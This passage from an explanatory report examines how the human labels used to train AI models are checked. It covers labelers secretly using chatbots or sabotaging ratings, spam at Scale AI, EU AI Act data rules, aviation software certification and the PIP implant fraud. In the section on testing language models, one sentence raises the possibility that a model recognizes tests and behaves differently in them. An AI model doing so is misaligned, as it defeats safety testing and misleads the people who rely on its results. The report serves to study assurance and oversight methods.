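Many tasks combine several roles. In the ibuprofen pair, A's cheerful tone is a matter of style, which the designers can decide, while the interaction between the drugs is a matter of fact. A single click on B records a judgment about both. Coyne recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities. He also suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why labelers so often disagree, so a low kappa can be a sign of poor instructions instead of careless labelers. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, had to make sure that outputs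 were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told by whose standard.

### Labelers who use chatbots

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues made an early estimate of how many crowd workers use a language model to do their work. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize texts, then used a classifier and keystroke records to look for signs of AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) gives the result as 33–46% of workers, while *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) gives 30–40%.

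Xu and Malkin ran their own test in the summer of 2025, with 250 people who answered questions about drones and privacy. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. On the platform Prolific, under 10% of participants in the basic survey appeared to have used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Every participant had an approval rating above 98% for past work, so a high rating did not rule out language model use.

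Asking people not to use AI seemed to work on Prolific, where Xu and Malkin found no AI use after the request. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, which lowered the quality of the answers. They had no independent way to confirm who had used AI, so all these figures are estimates, and they concern written survey answers. Clicking on A or B takes less effort than writing, so labelers may have less reason to use a chatbot, but a click also leaves no pasted text to find.

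Velutharambath and colleagues found that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing had noticed language-model use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. The most common clues were an AI-like style and very fast work. Of the 44 researchers, 14% had kept suspect answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

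Professional labeling has the same problem. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who work on OpenAI's models, two of them through the labeling company Mercor. One said that people lose their jobs for using AI "all the time". An internal document tells reviewers not to rely on AI detectors, and not to reveal what made them suspicious because labelers could then hide their AI use better. Mercor replied that its contracts prohibit using language models, that it invests in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms used AI to complete a task.

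An auditor at such a company would find a written ban, trained reviewers and a file of dismissals. These are evidence of a working procedure, but they don't show how many people broke the ban without being caught. A hundred dismissals could mean that the company catches nearly everyone or only one in ten. To find out, the auditor would need an independent measurement, such as keystroke records for a random sample of tasks.

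### Random clicks and deliberate sabotage

A fourth contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they choose answers at random or deliberately pick the worst one. The contractor was unsure how much difference this makes, because many other people rate the same material.

The reward-model formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of bad labels. Take the two-point gap at which honest labelers choose B about 88% of the time. If a fifth of the labels come from people who click at random, B wins only about 80% of the time, and the learned gap shrinks to 1.4 points. If that fifth comes from people who always choose the opposite of what an honest labeler would, B wins about 73% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 1.0. In both cases the model still learns to prefer B, but less strongly. This assumes the bad labels are spread evenly. A few saboteurs who did most of the labels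 on one topic could reverse the preference there.

A company can catch a labeler who clicks at random by comparing enough of their labels with a careful labeler's, since the two will agree only half the time. If careful labelers agree with each other 80% of the time, as they did on helpfulness in the study by Banerjee and colleagues, the company would need roughly 15 shared items to catch about four in five random clickers while wrongly accusing about one careful labeler in 20. If careful labelers agree only 60% of the time, as they did on summarization, it would need about 150. A labeler who always picks the worst answer is easier to catch, because they agree with others much less than half the time.

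An auditor who only reads procedures would catch neither, but could catch both by having experts relabel a sample that includes enough labels from each person. A sample of 500 labels from a workforce of 10,000 would miss most people.

### Spam at Scale AI

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a 2025 report in the magazine Inc. about a project in which Scale AI, a large labeling company, supplied labels for Google's models. Internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and text written by GPT. Some of the work called for advanced degrees, but a former manager said that nobody verified the degrees. Some contributors who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Supervisors were advised to use ZeroGPT, a detector of AI-written text, although such tools are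 unreliable.

Scale AI said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Landymore gives no figure for how much spam reached Google, and the account relies largely on former workers and on documents that outsiders cannot examine.

If the former manager was right about the degrees, even a basic process audit would probably have caught the problem. If, say, 30% of contributors had no proof of the degree their project required, an auditor who checked 20 random personnel files would have a better than 99.9% chance of finding at least one gap. Widespread failures are much easier to find by sampling than the rare harmful labels in the Chinese example. An auditor would also have easily found another lapse at Scale AI, which Business Insider uncovered. TechRepublic's *Scale AI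 Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that anyone with the link could open project documents for major clients, and that some of the files were editable. Information security audits routinely check who can open and change files.

Returning spammers would be harder to find, because each new account looks like a new person. Anyone who reads the labels can easily recognize gibberish, but an auditor who reads only the procedure for removing it will learn only that the procedure exists. Fluent answers from GPT might go unnoticed in either case. An annual audit would also have happened only once or twice in the period the Scale AI documents cover.

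Scale AI's defense is that it removed the spam before delivery. An outside body could test this by drawing a random sample from the data as Google received it, having qualified people relabel the sample, and publishing the share that was spam.

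## Labeling in the European AI Act

An outside body could draw such a sample only if Scale AI or Google agreed. The EU's AI Act will give some outside bodies a legal right to examine training data, but only for certain high-risk systems and not before December 2027. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives as examples of high-risk systems software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, AI in robot-assisted surgery, and systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other features. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

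### What the Act requires of labels

Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its training, validation and testing data in ways "appropriate for the intended purpose". The provider's data practices must address "annotation, labelling, cleaning" and similar operations, according to point 2(c) of the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The article has no counterpart to the exams for labelers or the 5% limit in the Chinese standard. It is mostly management-based regulation, in which the provider decides how many people label each item and who reviews them, and must be able to defend those choices.

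Point 2(d) requires the provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure, which bears on whether the labeling rules capture the right thing. Suppose a company trains a CV sorter on 50,000 job applications that recruiters marked "suitable" or "unsuitable". "Suitable" could mean that a recruiter would invite the applicant to an interview or that the applicant would do the job well, and the label is direct evidence only of the first. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps against them. If the recruiters all marked down women who had taken maternity leave, their labels would be a problem under the Act even though the recruiters agreed perfectly with one another.

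Article 10(3) requires data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and situations the system is meant for. The data must also be complete and "free of errors", but only "to the best extent possible". The Commission's non-binding summary leaves out that qualification, which makes the rule look stricter than it is. The article sets no maximum error rate.

"Free of errors" also implies that each item has a correct label. For a medical scan, a biopsy can show whether the label "tumor" was right. No such test exists for most CVs, or for pairs of chatbot answers on which careful people disagree. In these cases the provider will probably have to count departures from its own labeling rules as errors.

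Preference data may not always fall under Article 10. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) limit training data to data used for "fitting its learnable parameters", meaning those of the AI system. Direct preference optimization uses labels this way. In reinforcement learning with human feedback, developers use the labels to fit a reward model, which is usually not part of the product, so a provider could argue that the labels are not training data for the system. This argument seems weak because the labels still shape the system through the reward model's scores, but courts will have had little reason to consider it before the rules apply.

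The provider must describe all this in technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, including where the data came from, how the provider selected it, and "labelling procedures (e.g. for supervised learning)". The annex has no other requirement specific to labeling, such as reporting error rates, agreement between labelers or their qualifications, so a provider could arguably comply by briefly describing its procedure. Another entry is more useful for judging alignment, because it requires the provider to explain what the system is "designed to optimise for".

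### Who checks which systems

The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III and has two assessment procedures of its own. Products such as medical devices instead go through the procedures in their own sectors' laws, which Annex I lists.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
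| Other listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices (Annex I, section A) | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is a certification body that an EU member state has designated to assess products under EU law. The CV sorter will never need one under the Act. Its provider follows *Annex VI*, which has three steps:

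1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, including those on data.
3. It verifies that its development process and its monitoring after release match the documentation.

This is a first-party assessment, so nobody outside the provider checks the conclusion before the system goes on sale, though authorities can investigate later. A provider that wanted to know about its labels could still learn a lot from it.

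### What a notified body can examine

The second procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, is much more demanding. The provider submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system to a notified body. The notified body assesses the quality management system first, then the documentation for each AI system. If its work requires it, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate.

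With that access, a notified body could have radiologists relabel a random sample of scans and count the disagreements. The annex neither requires this nor sets a sample size. The body can't tell from the data alone whether a radiologist or a student labeled a scan, but it may demand further evidence, which could include work logs.

The notified body may also require the provider to run more tests. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only by making a reasoned request, after exhausting all other reasonable means of verifying conformity. Process evidence about the data is therefore easier to get under Annex VII than access to the model.

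If the training data doesn't meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain what was wrong with the data. The provider must then retrain the system before applying again. Under the Chinese standard, a company that finds too many bad labels discards a batch. Under the AI Act, a provider could lose an entire training run, which gives it a strong reason both to check its labels early and to dispute what counts as an error.

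After certification, the body carries out periodic audits and may test the system again. The provider must let it into the premises where design, development and testing take place. It is unclear whether these include the offices of a labeling contractor in another country. Article 25(4) requires the provider and suppliers of services "used or integrated" in the system to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs to comply. These suppliers probably include labeling companies.

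The provider normally chooses the notified body, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. For systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority takes the notified body's place. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and a biometric system that uses it, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the assessment. The Commission then appoints a notified body to act on its behalf, but the provider still pays that body directly. People in Europe have long asked how much a provider's money affects a notified body's judgment, and a scandal over breast implants there led to stricter rules for these bodies.

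### Where the Act requires results

The Act also requires evidence of how the finished system performs. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness (working reliably despite faults or unusual inputs) and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout its life. The technical documentation must include the metrics, the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also state the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. After release, the provider must monitor the system's performance.

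Article 15 sets no pass mark, unlike the Chinese output test, which has a 90% threshold. This is understandable, since a good score for a credit model might be a terrible one for a surgical robot. But it means that the provider proposes the appropriate level and, for most of the uses in Annex III, also approves it.

Accuracy tests also depend on labels, because somebody has to decide what the right answers are. Take a yes-or-no question where the system is right with probability a and each test label is wrong with probability e. If the two kinds of error are independent, the system matches the label whenever both are right or both are wrong:

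measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 8% of the test labels are wrong, a system that is right 95% of the time will score about 88% (0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08), so it will look worse than it is.

Labeling errors are more worrying when they are not independent. Suppose the same recruiters label both the training and the testing data, and their shared prejudice makes 8% of their labels wrong. A CV sorter that copied them perfectly would score 100% while being wrong about 8% of applicants, and nobody could discover this from the score. An assessor would need to know who labeled the test set and what rules they followed, and might ask a different group to relabel part of it. Article 10 helps because it also covers testing data, even for high-risk systems that involve no training.

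### The unfinished dataset standard

Official standards, which EU law calls harmonised standards, are supposed to fill in the details that the Act leaves open. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains that once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that conforms to the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is the incentive for using it.

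Of these standards, prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, matters most for labels. It will contain requirements as well as guidance, whereas ISO/IEC 5259-4 contains only guidance. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, it defines metrics and methods for assessing whether data is representative, relevant, complete and correct. That could eventually give "free of errors" a measurable meaning.

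The mathematician James Davenport leads the working group on the standard. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines the June 2025 draft, which has one section for raw data and another for labels. The section on labels includes subsections on "poisoned annotations", which are labels that someone has corrupted on purpose, and on removing bias from labels. These subsections refer to the standards on cybersecurity and bias, so an assessor might need all three documents to judge a single set of labels. Another section of the draft covers the "semantic independence" of testing data. Davenport also asked for more experts and suggestions, especially on dataset governance.

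According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, work on prEN 18284 formally began in September 2024. The standard was still a draft in October 2026, and the final version may differ a good deal from the 2025 outline.

The dataset standard could improve labeling rules but reduce the number of outsiders who look at the labels. Providers of biometric systems must go to a notified body until harmonised standards cover all the requirements. After that, a provider that has applied the standards in full may choose to assess itself under Annex VI. Some product manufacturers will have a similar option.

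### The finished quality-management standard

EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, is the first standard written to support the Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft did not get the required level of approval in a public enquiry that closed in January. The standards organizations CEN and CENELEC approved it in June and published it in July. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

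EN 18286 probably changes less for labels than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it states that "This standard changes everything". The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for managing data, including labeling. Conforming to it does not create a presumption that the data itself meets Article 10.

Another planned standard, prEN 18285, should help notified bodies carry out assessments under Annex VII. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, expects it to set out the types of evidence required for each part of the Act. The standard could settle whether a notified body should normally read labels or only descriptions of them.

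### Later dates and older systems

The EU postponed the rules partly because standards were missing. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, the rules apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to products from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real", and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU mainly gained time. That is a fair description for labeling, since the regulation did not change the wording on labeling in Article 10.

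Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could start selling its CV sorter in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without assessing the recruiters' labels under the Act. It is not obvious whether retraining it on new labels would count as a significant design change. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

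### General-purpose models

Most concerns about alignment involve general-purpose models, which power chatbots and AI agents. Separate rules have applied to these models since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Article 10 does not cover general-purpose models as such, and neither Annex VI nor Annex VII applies to them.

Providers of these models have three main duties to disclose information about data, all in Article 53:

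- They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, who can request it. It covers the type and origin of the data, how the provider selected and filtered it, the number of data points, and methods for detecting unsuitable sources and bias.
- They must give companies that build on the model a shorter set of information, which also covers the type and origin of the data.
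- They must publish a summary of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

The first two duties do not apply to most free and open-source models. None of the three specifically includes labeling procedures, although "curation methodologies" could be read to cover them. The public summary is mainly about sources, such as scraped websites and licensed collections, so a reader may not learn who compared the chatbot's answers, or whether a person did.

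For the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", the documentation must also describe adaptations of the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to explain their preference data, but the description goes to the authorities, not the public. Providers must also evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and reduce the risks they find. The Act therefore relies more on testing than on examining labels for the models that matter most for alignment.

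Both sets of rules apply when someone builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model. If the CV sorter uses a chatbot's underlying model, the sorter's provider can document the recruiters' labels but may know nothing about the millions of preference labels used to train that model. Under Article 25(4), the provider must agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information and access it needs, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 allows fines for breaching this duty.

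A similar duty applies when someone else turns a company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The company must share documentation and known weaknesses with the new provider and give it access for testing. The company is exempt if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

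## Aircraft software: approval by process where testing cannot reach

Aviation regulators rely on process evidence more heavily than the AI Act does. They approve the software that flies an airliner largely based on how its makers specified, wrote and checked it. The usual target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours, and nobody can test software long enough to show that it meets that target.

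The target is less extreme than it looks. If one critical system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in that system over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). An airliner has many critical systems.

### The limit of testing

Suppose software fails with probability r in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − r)^n, or approximately e^(−rn). For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, a tester needs enough trials that software with a rate of r would pass them all only 5% of the time:

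e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

If each hour of flight is a trial and r is one in a billion, the software must run for three billion hours without failing, which is about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli start from a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they note that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

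The 95% describes how often the test would catch bad software, not the probability that this particular software is good. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to calculate the probability of future failures directly. For an observer with no prior opinion, software that has run for t hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds for the next thousand, but not for the next million. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds for a million must start out more or less believing that the software will run that long without failing. Evidence about the development process is one possible source of that belief.

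### A harm once in a million conversations

The same formula applies to a language model if each conversation is a trial. The table assumes that a person needs one minute to judge a conversation and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Rate of serious harm to rule out | Harmless conversations needed | Time to judge them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 working years |
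| 1 in a million | 3 million | 25 working years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 25,000 working years |

One serious harm per million conversations is a low rate for any single user, but a service with ten million conversations a day would cause about ten such harms daily. Ruling out that rate by testing is expensive but feasible, especially with an AI judge. A judge that recognizes only four harms in five raises the number of conversations needed from three million to 3.75 million, but if it has the same blind spot as the model, no number is enough. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes the same shift in ordinary software, where faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the judging of answers now matter more.

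All three million conversations must also be harmless. If one causes harm, the tester needs about 4.7 million conversations with no second harm to support the same claim. If the developer retrains the model to remove the harm, the count should start again, because the retraining may have introduced a new one.

All these figures assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 is about combining medicines, as in the ibuprofen example, and the model gives dangerous advice in one in 1,000 of those, so that the overall rate of dangerous advice is one in a million. If only one test conversation in 10,000 is about combining medicines, the model has a 74% chance of passing all three million tests. The assumption also fails if a model can recognize tests and behaves differently in them.

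A developer who suspected a problem with medicines could rule out a rate of one in 1,000 on that topic with 3,000 conversations. Targeted tests need far fewer conversations than random ones, but someone has to know which topics to test.

### Two shortcuts that fall short

Frequent faults show up early in testing, so each further improvement in reliability takes longer to achieve. This limits what testers can extrapolate from the faults they have already fixed. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system whose developers corrected faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Developers who search for a chatbot's bad answers and train them away will probably meet the same difficulty.

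Another idea is to have three separate teams each write a version of a program, then use the output that the majority of versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested this assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly.

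This matters for labeling companies that have three people vote on each pair. If each labeler is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But a subtle drug interaction could fool all three, and voting catches few errors on such questions.

### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. RTCA, an American aviation standards organization, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. Companies may propose another way of satisfying regulators, but few do.

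Before DO-178C applies, engineers assess what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
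| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The developer must trace each requirement in both directions. Suppose one requirement is that the autopilot disconnects when the pilot pulls hard on the control column. Engineers break it down into detailed requirements, programmers write code for each, and testers write tests from the requirements. A reviewer can start from the requirement and find the code and tests, or start from a line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. The developer must explain or remove any code that nobody can trace to a requirement.

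Testers then measure how much of the code the tests ran. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the autopilot disconnects when the pilot pulls the column or when two sensors disagree, the tests must include one case with only the pull, one with only the disagreement, and one with neither. The regulator, or someone acting for it, typically reviews the project at four points, from the initial plans to the finished software.

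Calling this "process evidence" is slightly misleading, because the reviewers read the actual program that will fly. Of the 71 objectives for Level A, 43 concern verification, meaning reviews and tests of the requirements, design, code and test results. A certifier who inspects labels sees nothing comparable, because the labels aren't part of the finished model. Nobody can trace one of the model's internal numbers back to the label on the ibuprofen pair, or to the rule the labeler followed.

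### What compliance is worth

DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software that meets its objectives. The reason given in an earlier version was that the available methods for estimating software errors could not be trusted enough. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini summarized this position as a demand for a very low failure probability, for which "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". In 2011 they conceded that some people had called the summary a caricature, but stood by the criticism. There was still little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the chances of success. Experts could not even agree on what compliance with IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, implied about a system's reliability.

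A company's good record with a method gives only limited assurance about its next product. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. For an observer who began with no opinion, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product is not good enough. The calculation also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. A labeling company could count its last ten datasets as successes at the one-in-a-million level only if somebody had tested each resulting model on three million conversations.

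Defenders of the standard say that no fatal airliner crash has been traced to certified code that failed to implement its requirements. This is impressive, and critics have no rival method with a better record. But if one type of aircraft has flown 300 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, the 3/r formula only supports a failure rate below one in 100 million hours, which is ten times the target. Pilots, backup systems and the habit of investigating every serious incident also deserve some of the credit, so we can't tell from the record how much DO-178C contributed. Littlewood and Strigini add that some defenders justify the existing approach by saying that testing is impossible. That explains why regulators need other evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence they use stronger.

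The 2011 article suggests a better way to interpret such evidence. Careful development aims to remove every fault, so it is mainly evidence about the probability that the software has no faults at all, not about any particular failure rate. In an invented example, good process evidence gives a model a 90% chance of never causing a certain harm and a 10% chance of causing it once in a million conversations. After 100,000 harmless test conversations, the 90% rises only to 90.9%. If weaker process evidence supports only 50%, the same test raises that to 52.5%. Nearly all the confidence still comes from the process evidence, so it is only as sound as the reasons for choosing 90% or 50%. After three million harmless conversations, the figures are 99.4% and 95.3%, and the process evidence matters much less.

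Some regulators have avoided depending on such estimates. Draft British guidance from 1991 told nuclear engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and to rely on separate safety mechanisms for any greater reliability. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure can support a claim that software fails no more often than that. Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini were discouraged to find that a proposed British reactor's protection system needed a failure probability of at most one in a billion.

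### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157.

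The software met its requirements, which allowed it to move the stabilizer a long way, repeatedly, based on readings from one sensor. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic in its safety assessment because it assumed that pilots would recognize and counteract it within about four seconds.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had checked this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but had not simulated the false sensor reading, which also set off alarms in the real flights. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. A few well-chosen tests could therefore have revealed the danger, and the 2012 test apparently did.

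Applying DO-178C more strictly would probably not have helped. The standard starts from the requirements for the whole system and checks the software against them. Other guidance covers the safety assessment behind those requirements. If that assessment underestimates a danger, the requirements may be unsafe, and the software may also be assigned a lower software level and receive less scrutiny. Boeing eventually fixed MCAS by changing what it was supposed to do. It now compares both sensors and activates only once for each high-nose event.

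These crashes do not contradict the defenders' claim about the safety record, because the code implemented its requirements. That makes the claim less reassuring, since passengers also need the requirements to be safe.

Labels can fail in the same way when the labeling rules reward the wrong thing, like the rule to prefer the friendlier answer about ibuprofen. An auditor could trace every label to that rule and find that independent reviewers had approved them all. Adding reviewers would only make the labels follow the rule more consistently.

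To address this problem, a certificate would have to cover the reasoning behind the rules, including what would happen to users if a model followed them exactly. Boeing did a similar analysis, so an auditor who only confirmed that it existed would have learned little. An auditor of labeling rules would need to test the assumptions behind them, for instance by asking pharmacists to evaluate the answers the rules favor.

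### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to extend aviation's approach to cover machine learning, but tracing is the main obstacle. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) explains that engineers may be unable to describe a trained model's behavior fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, and that this behavior cannot be separated from the data and the learning process.

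EASA's concept paper of March 2024 therefore proposes "learning assurance". This means planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements and copes with situations it hasn't seen. For a system that finds the runway in a camera image, the main steps would be:

1. Engineers define the conditions that the system must handle, such as altitudes, weather and light, and set quality requirements for the data.
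2. They collect images that cover those conditions, and people or software label the runways.
3. They divide the images into separate sets for training, for tuning and for the final test, and verify the data throughout.
4. They train the model, test it on the final set, install it in the aircraft's system and verify it again there.

The company applying for approval must create, refine and review the labeling rules itself. If it outsources the labeling, it must set the quality the supplier has to achieve. The objective for labels sets no maximum error rate, so the rules on labeling are management-based, like those in the AI Act. But they are part of a larger procedure that also tests the model, which makes it harder to get a bad model approved just because its labels are tidy.

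EASA also expects developers to show that their data is complete. One method is to divide the range of conditions into cells and count the images in each. Three factors, each split into ten bands, produce 1,000 cells. Eight factors produce 100 million, and most will be empty. EASA accepts that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work. Judging it for a chatbot's data would be harder still, because nobody can list all the factors that might distinguish users' requests.

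Under the concept paper, EASA will at first accept models trained on labeled data only if none of their components is at Level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. For models that learn from unlabeled data, it will accept only components at Level D. EASA set these limits because it has little operating experience with the guidance and because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives are not yet available. So EASA, which has perhaps the most experience of any regulator with process evidence, is not yet willing to rely on this kind for the functions where testing is least adequate.

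### Where the rules stand in 2026

The 2024 paper does not cover large language models and leaves reinforcement learning for later. In June, EASA (2026) released a new version for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate without a person present. The comment period ended on 12 August.

EASA is also preparing binding rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA describes them as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include the data requirements in Article 10. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is supposed to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

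The industry is writing its own standard for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International, an engineering standards organization, calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their joint committee dates from 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. They missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish supporting documents in mid-2027, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, a training method many chatbot developers use.

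## The PIP breast implants and the body that certified their maker

Reviewers of aircraft software read the program that will fly, but European certifiers of medical devices used to rely much more on the manufacturer's procedures. Germany's TÜV Rheinland certified PIP, a French maker of breast implants, for more than 12 years. For most of that time, PIP was filling implants with unapproved silicone.

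Jean-Claude Mas founded Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in 1991. To sell implants in the EU, PIP needed a certificate from a notified body of its choice, which it paid.

### What TÜV examined

TÜV audited PIP's quality system, the written procedures and records meant to ensure that each implant matched its approved design. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to examine the design itself. The design file listed a medical-grade gel from the supplier Nusil, and PIP had to tell TÜV before changing any raw material.

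*État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires*, a 2012 report by France's health ministry and its medical products agency, AFSSAPS, lists 12 TÜV audits of PIP after a preliminary visit in 1996. All 12 ended favorably. The last was in January 2010, seven weeks before French inspectors discovered the fraud. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV announced all its visits between 1998 and 2008, and in those years it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

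### How PIP hid the gel

PIP mixed its own gel from industrial silicone oils. Mas told inspectors that he had always used this gel in the smooth and textured implants, but that some other models contained Nusil, the approved gel. So an auditor who asked to see the approved gel could have found real drums and invoices. The design file and the production records for each batch named only Nusil. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that a former employee said PIP kept a second database to get past the certifier's checks.

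AFSSAPS missed the substitution too. When it inspected PIP in June 2001, it noticed that one batch contained the two components of Nusil gel in a ratio of 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. PIP recalled the batch, blamed a weighing error and promised better checks, and AFSSAPS closed the matter in December. The inspectors had examined the records closely enough to find a 10% error, but the recipe for the substitute gel wasn't in those records.

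### How inspectors found it

By the end of 2009, AFSSAPS had received these reports of ruptured silicone implants:

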